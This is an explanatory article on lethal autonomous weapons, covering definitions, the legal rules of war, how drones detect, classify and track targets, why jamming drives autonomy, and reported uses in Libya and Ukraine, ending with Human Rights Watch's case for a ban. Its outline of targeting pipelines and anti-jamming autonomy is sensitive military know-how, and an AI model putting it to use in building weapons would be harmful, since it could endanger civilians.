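# Lethal autonomous weapons: drones and other armed machines that act without direct human command

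## What an autonomous weapon is and how it differs from an ordinary computer

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. One example is the US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles and aircraft approaching a ship. It entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes how the gun searches for a threat, tracks it, fires and checks the result with no input from an operator during the engagement. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a special role in the law of war, reports in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) that armed forces already use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally away from civilians and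 often under human supervision. It adds that recent trends are loosening those limits. Governments have discussed what to do about autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that decide by consensus.

The software in a new autonomous weapon can resemble the software on an ordinary computer and make the same mistakes. If a laptop mislabels a photograph, its user can ignore the wrong answer. An armed drone that makes the same kind of mistake, such as identifying a farmer's pickup as a military truck, can kill someone who was not using the drone and may not have known it was there.

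An autonomous weapon differs from an ordinary computer partly because it acts physically on the world. In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, the law professor Ryan Calo (2015) uses a common definition of a robot as an object that senses the world, processes what it senses and acts on the world. A laptop with a camera senses and does some processing, but it does not act. A remote-control car with a camera senses and acts, but the person holding the controls does the processing. An autonomous weapon does all three, and it acts by firing or exploding.

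Autonomous weapons also differ from ordinary software in who bears their errors. When ordinary software fails, it mostly harms the person who chose to run it. Calo recounts how American courts moved early to limit software makers' liability, for instance over lost data, and cites a 1979 commentator who thought that buyers might be knowingly accepting the risk of defects. That argument does not apply to a person on the road beneath a drone. Whether a target or a bystander, that person has agreed to nothing and cannot tell the machine that it is wrong or appeal to someone who could overrule it. Nor can anyone reverse a mistaken killing, as a bank can unfreeze an account it froze by mistake.

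Speed makes this worse. Trading software also acts faster than people can follow, and Calo mentions the 2010 stock market "Flash Crash." But a weapon may detect and kill someone within a few seconds, before a supervisor has time to notice that something is wrong.

The last difference, which has no close parallel in office software, is that whoever switches on an autonomous weapon may not know whom it will attack, or exactly when and where. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) makes this central to its account, in which the machine, once activated, determines where, when and against what it applies force. The ICRC (2021) likewise traced the risks of these weapons to the difficulty of anticipating and limiting their effects.

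A driverless car shares several of these features. It can kill a pedestrian within a second, and the pedestrian never agreed to ride in it. But the car's makers count that death as a failure, while an autonomous weapon that kills may have worked exactly as its makers intended. When the situation is unclear, braking is usually the safe response for a car, but a ship may be lost if its missile-defence gun doesn't fire.

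### Calo's three marks of a robot, and Balkin's reply

Calo was writing about robots in general, most of them civilian. He named three qualities that set them apart from the internet as a problem for law.

Embodiment combines software with the power to do physical harm. Data spreads easily, and many people can alter a program. When that program controls a machine that moves, the results become hard to foresee from the outside. Calo observes that a slight change in the code can make one robot act nothing like another built exactly the same way. A software update could therefore change what a drone attacks without changing how the drone looks.

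Emergence is useful behaviour that a system's makers did not predict. Calo preferred the word to "autonomy" because he saw little gain in pretending that robots have intentions. Criminal courts ask what a defendant intended or knew, and civil courts ask what the defendant could have foreseen. Calo worried that both questions become harder to answer when people have deliberately built a system to find its own solutions.

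Social valence is people's tendency to respond to robots as if they were alive. Soldiers have put themselves in danger to save military robots. In experiments by the psychologist Peter Kahn and colleagues, people found it hard to treat personified robots as mere objects, even though they did not think the robots were alive.

The three qualities do not apply equally well to autonomous weapons. All such weapons are embodied. Emergence may describe a drone whose software learned from examples to recognise vehicles, but it poorly describes a 1970s gun that fires on fast objects heading for a ship. Social valence matters mainly for the soldiers who work beside the machine, since the people it attacks may never see it.

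Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, thought it was a mistake to look for a technology's essential qualities. In *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015), he argued that the features that matter depend on how people use the technology, and that people keep finding new uses. Thirty years earlier, he wrote, someone might have called the ability to make a call away from home an essential feature of the mobile phone. Even physical injury stands out in robotics partly because courts and Congress had already limited liability for the financial and other non-physical harms that digital technology causes.

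Balkin proposed replacing Calo's third quality with a "substitution effect", in which people treat a machine as a stand-in for a human being, but only for certain purposes, and stop doing so when it suits them. For example, a government might send robots to war instead of soldiers because robots have no families and do not come home in body bags, so losing them erodes public support less. Balkin also expected people to take credit for what their robots do well and to blame unpredictability when the robots do harm. In his view, anyone dealing with a robot is dealing with the people who deployed it, even without realising it.

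Balkin's argument is stronger than Calo's when applied to weapons, as an example from Sari shows. An operator can fire a homing missile at one particular target and rely on the missile's seeker to find it. If the operator widens the search area so that the seeker may lock on to any target of the same class, the missile is closer to being an autonomous weapon, even though its parts are the same. Calo is still right that a weapon's mistakes physically injure people, however it is used.

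### Where the last human decision falls

If use matters more than hardware, we should look for the last decision a person makes before the weapon strikes. For example, a small drone carrying an explosive charge might take off from a field and fly eight kilometres to a road where a lorry is heading for the front.

The simplest version is a remotely piloted drone. An operator steers it, sees a lorry on the video and decides to attack. This last human decision is about that particular lorry and comes seconds before the explosion. Software may help with the flying. Calo notes that the pilots of some military drones just click on a point on a map and the aircraft goes there, but the operator still picks the target.

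A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or actions for a person to approve or reject. It marks the lorry on the screen as a probable ammunition carrier, an officer agrees, and the pilot attacks. The last human decision is still about this lorry, but the officer is now judging a proposal. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), describes a modest form of this, in which computer vision draws a human operator's attention to notable objects but cannot respond to them itself.

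Other decision-support systems do not run on drones. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes two that the Israeli military uses. Lavender gives individual people a risk score from data such as phone records, social media connections and frequent changes of address, and flags those with the highest scores for possible attack. Gospel proposes buildings, tunnels and other structures as targets. Israel maintains that a human operator must always approve a strike. Sari distinguishes such software from an autonomous weapon by this human decision, since the software only produces an assessment or a recommendation and has no physical effect on its own.

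A third version uses terminal guidance, software that steers the drone over the last stretch. The pilot marks the lorry from a kilometre away, jamming cuts the radio link, and the software completes the dive. A person still chose the lorry, but did so earlier and can no longer call off the attack if a bus pulls up beside it. Sellers often call this "last mile" autonomy. Wood and colleagues point out that the phrase covers both software that takes over when the link fails and weapons that make the final choice of target themselves within tight limits set by people.

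In the last version, the drone is an autonomous weapon, and no person chooses which lorry to hit. The operator loads a target profile, which is the pattern of sensor readings that the weapon treats as a target, here the shape and heat of a military lorry. The operator then marks out an area, sets a time limit and launches the drone. Twenty minutes later the drone finds a match and dives. The last human decision came at launch and concerned a type of object rather than this particular lorry, which may still have been in its depot at the time.

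Machines could in principle take over more than that. Wood and colleagues use "full mission autonomy" for a system that is given a broad goal by people and works out its own plan of attack. They report a test in which software from the German firm Helsing, supervised by a human on board, flew a Gripen fighter against a piloted one. Sari expects weapons in the field to keep doing a narrower job for the foreseeable future, mainly comparing what they detect with a profile that people defined in advance.

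Three stock phrases describe these arrangements. With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each attack, as in the piloted flight, with or without decision support. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon attacks by itself and a person can only stop it, as when a sailor supervises a missile-defence gun. With a human *out of* the loop, no one approves the attack or can stop it. The phrases are useful but crude, because they describe what a person has the power to do but not how much time or information that person has. A supervisor is on the loop whether they have two seconds to intervene or ten minutes. A weapon can also move from one category to another during flight. If jamming cuts off the supervisor of an autonomous drone, the human is out of the loop from then on, regardless of the procedures in the manual.

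### The definitions and the dispute over them

A 2023 US Defense Department directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets" without further action by its operator. The definition includes weapons whose operators can override them, so a weapon with a human on the loop still counts as autonomous. A "semi-autonomous" weapon, such as the imagined drone with terminal guidance, engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

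Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban on some of these weapons, defines them in almost the same way, as weapons that select and engage targets based on sensor processing instead of human inputs. It counts missile defences such as Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome among existing weapons with some degree of autonomy. The definition is deliberately broad because Human Rights Watch wants a treaty to cover every weapon of this kind, so that no troubling type escapes scrutiny. The treaty would prohibit only those that operate without meaningful human control (roughly, a person who understands the weapon and decides when, where and against what to use force) and those that target people. The Pentagon and its critics therefore mostly agree on what an autonomous weapon is but disagree about what to do about it.

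The newest definition is in a report that the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts adopted by consensus in Geneva on 4 September 2026. The report characterises a "lethal autonomous weapon system" as one or more weapons and pieces of technology that, "operating together", can identify, choose and attack a target without any action by their human operator. Unlike the American text, it also requires that the engagement result in loss of life.

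The group's phrase "operating together" may cause trouble. Sari examined it in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. A June 2026 draft had spoken of "functionally integrated" components, which excluded equipment that merely helps, such as a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery able to fire without it. "Operating together" is looser. In a network where one sensor spots an object, a computer elsewhere classifies it and a third unit fires, the components that make up the "system" can change from one attack to the next. The group's chair maintained that the new phrase means the same as the old one, but Sari doubts it.

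The other difficulty is the phrase "capable of". Read literally, it could cover a sensor that has never guided an attack but is able to. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, obliges its parties to review the legality of new weapons before using them, and this reading might extend that duty to equipment that people wouldn't ordinarily call a weapon. The phrase also weakens the condition about loss of life. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, note that a weapon meant only for destroying objects can still kill, for instance when debris from an intercepted missile falls on a town.

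Lundgren and Wood object more generally that the broad definition shared by Washington and the campaigners covers far too much. It includes missile interceptors and, on their reading, landmines, since a mine that a soldier has armed can later explode under someone without any further human act. Taken literally, the definition also covers combat dogs, the "bat bombs" that American researchers tried to develop in the Second World War, and even human soldiers, who can select and engage targets. A chatbot that picks out foreign citizens online and sends them propaganda might count too. Because the definition is based on what a weapon *can* do, a strict reader could also argue that it excludes a broken one.

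Informed people disagree about whether a landmine is an autonomous weapon. Sari argues that a mine doesn't select a target, because selecting means choosing among alternatives by some criterion, and a mine merely reacts to whoever steps on it. Yet Human Rights Watch lists weight, along with heat and sound, among the readings that can make up a target profile, and weight sets off a pressure mine. The word "select" doesn't settle whether a weapon must compare candidates or only detect that something meets a threshold. A mine counts as an autonomous weapon, though a very simple one, only if meeting a threshold is enough.

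Some definitions set a higher threshold for autonomy. In 2017 the British defence ministry reserved the term "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and said in the same document that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. Hardly anyone had weapons that met that definition. In 2022 the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed a more careful version, which requires an artificial agent that can change its own internal states to reach a goal and may also be able to change the rules by which it does so. Lundgren and Wood object that this definition settles in advance whether autonomous weapons should be permitted, because nobody could adequately test a weapon that rewrites its own rules in the field, so its use would be unlawful.

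One proposal starts with a short base definition, to which people add parts as they need them. It defines autonomous weapons as machine-based weapon systems that, if they function properly, can identify, select and engage targets after activation without human input at the time. "Machine-based" excludes dogs and soldiers, and "if they function properly" means that broken weapons still count. The additions specify how much autonomy the weapon has and in which tasks, whether its designers meant it to kill, whether it targets people or objects, whether it can move, whether it works in a swarm, and whether it attacks by explosion, jamming or computer code. The Phalanx gun would be classed as a defensive weapon against objects, fixed to its ship. A drone that hunts people by their body heat would meet the same base definition but differ in almost all the additions.

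This is a sensible way to keep people from misunderstanding one another, and it explains how someone can consistently defend Phalanx and condemn the heat-seeking drone. A treaty drafter would still have to decide which additions should trigger a ban, and Lundgren and Wood do not claim otherwise.

### The legal rules that apply

Whatever the definition, people who use these weapons in war must obey international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which limits whom the parties may attack and how. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI confirm that this law covers all means and methods of warfare. *Distinction* is the duty to attack only fighters and military objects, never civilians. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military gain. *Precautions* are the steps planners must take before an attack, above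 all doing everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Nobody may attack a person who is *hors de combat* ("out of the fight") through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness. The related ban on "no quarter" forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC (2026) sees a risk that autonomous weapons will lead to violations of that ban.

The duty of precaution becomes difficult to apply in the case of the imagined lorry. Sari reads the ICRC as requiring the operator to finish verifying the target before launching the weapon. The operator could then launch only when sure that whatever matches the profile in that area will be a lawful target. Sari himself argues that the duty attaches to the particular object under attack and so continues until the weapon has found it, which would mean that the weapon must do some of the checking after the last human decision.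 Proportionality also depends on this verification, because nobody can weigh civilian harm against the value of a target before establishing that the target is military.

Police work under stricter rules, which come from human rights law. According to Human Rights Watch, an officer's use of force must be necessary for a legitimate aim and proportionate, and lethal force must be a last resort to protect life. United Nations principles of 1990 allow firearms only in a few situations, such as defence against an imminent threat of death or serious injury. "Proportionate" has a different meaning here than in war, because it limits force to what the threat posed by the person justifies. A soldier may generally shoot an enemy fighter who is threatening nobody at that moment, but a police officer may not shoot a suspect in that situation. The ICRC concludes that using autonomous weapons against people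 in law enforcement would probably be incompatible with these rules.

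## How these weapons find and attack a target, and where they have been used

Most autonomous weapons follow some form of the steps that the imagined drone takes to hunt and attack a lorry. Some need only a simple test to recognise a target, such as checking the speed of an incoming missile, while others have to interpret a camera picture.

### From activation to impact

Before launch, the operator sets the drone's target profile, search area and time limit. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints a 2021 statement in which the ICRC calls a target profile "a generalized approximation of a type of target". The drone can therefore establish only that something resembles a military lorry, and a civilian lorry of the same make may also resemble one.

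A sensor then takes readings. A camera records light, a thermal camera records heat, and a radar sends out radio waves and picks up the echoes. A passive receiver only picks up transmissions from other sources. Software searches the readings for anything that stands out from the background, such as a warm patch on a cold road. This step, called detection, establishes only that something is there.

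Next the software compares the object with the target profile. In older weapons, engineers wrote the test by hand, such as whether the object was approaching above a certain speed. Many newer ones use machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself until its answers match the labels on a large set of pictures. Such a program usually produces a score, and people decide beforehand how high the score must be. If this confidence threshold is 0.80, an object that scores 0.87 counts as a lorry and one that scores 0.74 does not. Raising the threshold makes the drone pass over more real targets, while lowering it makes the drone attack more things that are not targets. Unless someone has checked the scores against real results, a score of 0.87 may not mean that the software is right 87 times in 100.

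Once it has a match, the weapon tracks the object by taking new readings many times a second, linking each one to the same object and predicting where that object will be on impact. Smoke, trees or a second lorry overtaking the one being tracked can make the software lose the target, and it may then follow the wrong vehicle.

Finally, the weapon attacks or breaks off. It may break off because the score has dropped, the target has left the area, time has run out, or a supervisor with a working radio link has cancelled the attack. A gun can then wait for the next target, and a circling drone can go back to searching, but a drone in the last second of its dive usually can't do either.

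### Four families of weapon

Close-in defences such as Phalanx attack missiles and aircraft only near the ship they protect. Each engagement lasts seconds, although the crew can leave the gun switched on for as long as they expect an attack. The target profile is based mostly on movement, which works well because few harmless things fly very fast straight at a warship. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopaedia entry on autonomous weapons, describes a similar process for Israel's Iron Dome, in which radar identifies an object and the system then uses features such as direction and speed to determine whether it is a viable target. A sailor can switch the Phalanx gun off, but *Warfare* still classes both systems as out-of-the-loop weapons because a person's ability to monitor and react is so far below the machine's.

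Radar-seeking loitering munitions cover more ground and take much longer. A loitering munition is a flying bomb that circles an area until an operator or its own sensors find a target, then dives on it. The classic example is the Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries developed in the 1980s to destroy air defences. According to an article in The Verge by James Vincent, which Rešlová reprints, soldiers fire it from the ground into a target area, where it can circle for up to nine hours, scanning for emissions from air-defence radars. Crews often switch off their radars to avoid such weapons, but the Harpy can wait for them to switch the radars on again.

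The Harpy's target profile is narrow. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Vincent that a child in the street won't be carrying a high-powered radar. But a radar signal doesn't show who is near the radar, and after nine hours the operator's information about the area may be badly out of date. Other weapons work the same way with different sensors. Wood and colleagues list an American anti-ship missile that can pick specific ships out of a group, and the Brimstone anti-tank system.

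Camera-guided attack drones with terminal guidance have the narrowest task, since they usually attack only the object the operator has marked. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported that the distance at which their software can recognise a target had grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat and two kilometres in ideal conditions. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour would cover the last kilometre in 36 seconds.

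The software can also help find some targets. Martyshchenko, in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, a Radio Svoboda report on Ukrainian units, quotes a user as saying that the operator may not even see a target when the software is already drawing a square around it from a kilometre away. The drone combines decision support with terminal guidance if the operator has to approve that target, but it is an autonomous weapon if nobody does.

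Pictures are harder to interpret than radar signals, because a lorry looks different from every angle and crews cover it with mud and netting. According to CSIS, Ukrainian firms train small models on small sets of images, so that the models run on cheap chips and engineers can retrain them quickly. The South Korean firm Hanwha, by contrast, advertises an anti-tank missile whose software was trained on more than 800,000 frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this equals between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of film, depending on the frame rate, and doubt that it is enough. The comparison is slightly unfair, since well-chosen still pictures vary more than neighbouring frames of a film, but the number of frames alone is a poor measure of reliability.

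A fixed sentry gun covers one place. *Warfare* gives the example of a gun that selects and engages any moving object within a set area once a commander switches it on. It could stay on for months. Because the area is fixed, the gun's owners can fence it off and put up warnings. But the target profile is very broad, since it fits refugees and cows as well as soldiers. By contrast, the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* describes machine guns from the Ukrainian firm DevDroid that track targets with the help of AI but remain under remote control.

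### Why jamming pushes drone makers towards autonomy

A remotely piloted drone normally needs a radio link to send video to its pilot and receive commands. A jammer disrupts this link with radio noise. The link is weakest near the target, where the drone is far from its pilot, low to the ground and close to the enemy's jammers. An ordinary drone that loses its link there will probably miss or crash.

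Some drones avoid jamming by replacing the radio link with a thin optical fibre that carries the video and the commands. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that these now make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The pilot of a fibre-optic drone can see and steer all the way to the target, so the figure, though it covers a single force, is evidence that an army can keep people in the decision despite jamming. However, the drone can go no further than its cable allows.

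Alternatively, the drone can finish the attack on its own. The Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Drones, which Wood and colleagues cite, sells a "Last Mile module" for this purpose. NDTV's *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies*, an Associated Press report, describes many newer systems as designed to shift towards autonomous operation and stay on target despite jamming.

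How much autonomy a drone needs depends on when it loses the radio link to its operator. If the link fails in the last kilometre, terminal guidance is enough. But if jamming covers the whole route, or the target is beyond radio range, the operator can't see the video or mark a target. The drone can still fly to fixed coordinates, as cruise missiles have long done, which works against a building but not against a lorry that has since driven off. To hit the lorry, the drone has to find it by itself, which makes it an autonomous weapon.

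Armies also jam satellite navigation, so a drone may need software just to find its way. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), another CSIS study, attributes Russia's move away from remote control to jamming, the loss of GPS and the enormous number of drones that both sides lose.

Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, which adds to the pressure for autonomy. CSIS found that people can learn to use a drone's autonomous features in half an hour to a day, whereas piloting used to take long practice. Another attraction of autonomy is speed. Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's new AI centre, told the Associated Press, "We need to be faster than the enemy in decision-making."

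If jamming stops working, defenders will have to fool the drone's recognition software instead. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) reports that AI-equipped drones are becoming more common in the war, and discusses whether dummy targets can deceive them. CSIS says the software can detect some decoys and camouflage that fool people, but that makers must keep updating it with new battlefield data as the enemy changes its tricks.

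### Libya, 2020

The most famous case of an autonomous weapon attacking people comes from Libya, and the evidence is weak. In March 2020, forces of the UN-backed government in Tripoli broke out of the city and drove back troops led by the commander Khalifa Haftar. A year later, a UN panel of experts reported that retreating troops and supply convoys had been attacked by remotely piloted aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. According to the panel, these weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". Several news outlets concluded that this might have been the first time machines hunted people on their own.

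The panel's text does not establish this. The word "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or a piloted aircraft carried out a given attack. The Kargu-2 may also have had a link to an operator even if it could attack without one, and KPBS (2021) notes that people can operate it manually as well as autonomously. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) pointed out that the panel also did not specify whether the weapon killed anyone.

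The panel's next paragraph mentions "significant casualties", which seems to refer to destroyed equipment. The phrase comes directly after a reference to Haftar's Pantsir anti-aircraft missile systems, and the sentence goes on to describe how those systems were operating. Vincent took the phrase to mean losses among Haftar's forces. The attacking side also used howitzers and rocket launchers in the same offensive, so it would be hard to attribute a death to any one weapon.

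Experts read the report differently. Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" that software identified the targets. Jack McDonald, of the war studies department at King's College London, accepted that the Kargu-2 could attack autonomously but said that outsiders did not necessarily know whether it had. Most public information about its recognition software comes from the manufacturer, STM, which has an interest in selling the weapon and advertises machine learning that works against vehicles and people. The Kargu-2 was probably in Libya and may have attacked autonomously, but no public evidence shows that it killed anyone that way. Wreckage might not settle the matter because, as Kallenborn put it, "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually."

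### Ukraine: drones that finish the attack alone

The war in Ukraine has produced far more evidence, but many of the commonly quoted figures cover all drones, not just autonomous ones. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports former Ukrainian defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov's estimate of the share of battlefield strikes that drones carry out, which includes all piloted drones. Uncrewed ground vehicles are not necessarily autonomous either. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground vehicles and small drones and no infantry, and CSIS notes that people controlled all of these machines remotely. Al Jazeera's *What Do Ukraines Robot Soldiers Mean For The Future Of Warfare* likewise found that human operators had so far remained in control of Ukraine's ground robots.

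The use of terminal guidance is well established. Charter 97's *NYT* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting, reports that a growing number of drones at the front, including the jam-resistant Bumblebee, can complete the final stage of an attack without a person. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* dates Russia's first confirmed combat use of a Shahed long-range attack drone with a camera and an AI module to 19 June 2025. That drone also had a radio control system, so a person could still have been involved.

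The most widely quoted figures on effectiveness come from CSIS, which interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Drones that steered themselves hit their targets about 70 to 80% of the time, compared with 10 to 20% for those that did not. The study also found that units needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The two findings are consistent. If each drone hits with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, a unit needs on average 1/*p* drones per hit, which is five to ten at the lower rates and about 1.3 to 1.4 at the higher ones.

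CSIS also describes the improvement as "three to four times", which is correct if the starting point is 20%, but from 10% it would be at least sevenfold. The study gives no sample size, and some of the people it interviewed sell the equipment. A "hit" could mean that the drone came down within a reasonable distance of the target. Most importantly, the figures cover drones that steer themselves, usually to something a person has chosen, so they are not evidence of how well drones choose targets.

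TAF Drones advertises that its module can target precisely even when the target is moving, but Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that Ukraine's AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks. TAF's product may be better than others or may have improved since that report, but only field results could confirm this.

In 2024, according to CSIS, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about half of one per cent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. The share that could choose their own targets must have been smaller, since "AI-enhanced" includes help with navigation and terminal guidance. Russia was producing drones on a similar scale; *Autonomous Systems Wage War* cites President Putin's figure of 1.5 million in a year. There seems to be no reliable public figure for the share of either side's drones that chose their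 own targets in 2025 or 2026, but at this scale of production even a tiny share would mean thousands of weapons.

### Ukraine: drones that choose their own targets

The earliest claimed case is a test near the Ukrainian town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) cites a report of the test published on 10 June 2026. Operators reportedly switched drones into a "Terminator mode", and the drones then killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. The journal qualifies the account with "if confirmed". CSIS, whose research covers the same year, found that people still made the decisions to attack. Its researchers could have missed a small secret test, but for now the Chasiv Yar case remains a claim, made public about two years after the event.

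The evidence for the Russian V2U is better. Bondar compared Russian documents and more than 150 Telegram channels with interviews of Ukrainian soldiers and foreign experts, and concludes that Russia has "likely" used this fully autonomous drone in combat. Ukrainian specialists who took apart intercepted V2Us found a computer powerful enough to run recognition software, but none of the communication parts an operator would need to control the drones. Observers also saw V2Us fly through jamming, select targets independently and move in groups, apparently using visual markings on one another.

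The V2U's lack of parts for a link to an operator doesn't prove that it selects its own targets, because a missile flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need such a link either. The remaining evidence is the drone's computer and its observed behaviour, and the people best placed to examine both are fighting against Russia. It is therefore likely, but not certain, that the V2U selects its own targets.

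The best-documented deaths from autonomous weapons occurred on 6 July 2026 in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, when a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports the evidence from a New York Times investigation. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which sent out radio signals. Investigators who examined the wreckage of such drones found cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars, but no antennas for an operator. Ukrainian officials said the computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone was unencrypted, so experts could examine its stored pictures of the terrain and the code showing what kinds of target it had learned to recognise.

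According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the operators had sent the drone to that petrol station, and its software was trained to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded there before reaching the tanks. In the same article, Bondar calls this the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system causing civilian deaths. Bondar's April study had already mentioned civilian "casualties" from the V2U, but that word can mean people who were injured, not killed.

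The evidence for Zaporizhzhia is stronger than for Libya because investigators recovered hardware and code, but it has gaps. Meduza points out that the Times article showed the wreckage of two other drones, not the one that killed the three people. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its own, but this doesn't show what they were doing. The same module has turned up in a Russian cruise missile, where it might only help with navigation. The Insider, Meduza and Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) all relied on the Times, so they don't independently confirm its account.

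A report published three days before the deaths gives some separate support. In *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*, Kostenko (2026) reported a claim by the Ukrainian radio specialist known as "Flash" that Russia was already using autonomous Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia on a large scale. The drone probably flew without an operator and was probably meant to pick out its final target.

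It is less clear how much the drone chose for itself. People selected the petrol station, and the software was supposed to find a tank within it. This is closer to a missile that chooses its aim point than to a drone that searches a region for lorries. The drone still fits the definition of an autonomous weapon if the tank counts as the target, but a lawyer could argue that the target was the station. The three people died because the drone hit an obstacle, as a badly steered piloted drone might have done, and not because the software mistook them for something else.

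Ukraine is working on similar weapons. Fedorov said Ukrainian forces were testing AI systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. As of August 2026, Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those tests. Azhnyuk, a Ukrainian drone maker, told the BBC that thousands of computer-guided autonomous air-defence systems could be in place by the end of 2026. But the deputy defence minister, Yuriy Myronenko, said that such a system did not exist yet and that Ukraine had "partly implemented it in some devices".

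Some observers say that fully autonomous weapons do not yet exist. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* reached that conclusion from more than a dozen interviews, defining such a weapon as a drone that navigates, detects, selects and strikes without a pilot, "all in one package". The V2U meets that definition if it works as Bondar describes. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, made the more limited point in September that autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield, although hundreds or thousands could plausibly be operating within a few years. That is compatible with both Russia and Ukraine having already tried some.

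### Other conflicts

Evidence that an army owns or has fired an autonomous weapon does not establish that the weapon selected its own target in a particular attack, especially if an operator can also control it by hand. Lists of these weapons can therefore suggest a longer record of autonomous use than has been established. For example, Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) names Ukraine's Saker Scout, Russia's Lancet and Israel's Harpy and SkyStriker as autonomous weapons that integrate AI, and says that Libyan government forces "reportedly" used the Kargu-2.

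The same briefing describes how Israel used AI in Gaza and how the United States used it in its 2026 campaign against Iran, but those passages cover decision-support systems, not autonomous weapons. For these conflicts, as for Ukraine, outsiders depend heavily on what the armed forces disclose. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Al Jazeera that observers often have to take militaries at their word about how far humans were involved.

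## The case for prohibition: Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross

Human Rights Watch and the ICRC have both set out in detail which autonomous weapons a treaty should ban. Both would ban any that target people, but neither would ban all autonomous weapons, and a navy could probably keep a gun like Phalanx under either proposal, subject to rules. Human Rights Watch relies heavily on human rights law, which also binds the police, while the ICRC argues mainly from the law of war.

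### The reports since 2012

Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School published *Losing Humanity* in November 2012. It argued that fully autonomous weapons could not obey the law of war, above all the duty to tell fighters from civilians, and called for a ban before anyone fielded them. A month earlier, Human Rights Watch and several other organisations had formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which they launched publicly in London in April 2013. By 2025 the campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, had 270 member groups, according to Human Rights Watch.

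The same two organisations extended the argument in later reports. *Shaking the Foundations* (2014) applied human rights law, which also covers policing, and relied on the right to life, the right to a remedy and the principle of dignity. *Mind the Gap* (2015) concluded that commanders, programmers and manufacturers could all escape liability for an unlawful killing. *Heed the Call* (2018) turned to the Martens Clause, which appears in several treaties. The clause invokes "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" to protect people in war even where no specific rule does. *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) kept the three grounds from 2014 and added peaceful assembly, non-discrimination and privacy.

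Their demand has also changed. In 2012 they wanted to ban "fully autonomous" weapons. They now propose a treaty that covers every autonomous weapon, banning two kinds and regulating the rest, so they don't have to argue about how much autonomy counts as full.

### Six grounds, and what better technology could change

According to the 2025 report, an autonomous weapon would violate the right to life because it could not judge whether force was necessary or talk a suspect down. At a protest, it would have trouble telling violent people from peaceful ones, and fear of it might keep people at home. It would offend human dignity by reducing people to data points, and it would probably misidentify people from some groups more often than others. Its makers would have to invade people's privacy to build it. After an unlawful killing, the victim's family would probably have no remedy, because no court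 could fairly hold anyone responsible.

Human Rights Watch considers many of these problems "intrinsic and immutable", which is more convincing for some than for others. Better sensors and software could in principle reduce the errors behind the objections about life, assembly and discrimination. The report says machines seem unlikely ever to read human behaviour as well as people do. That may be right, but it is a forecast from April 2025, and AI has improved quickly since. One part of the assembly argument doesn't depend on errors, because a more capable weapon might frighten protesters even more.

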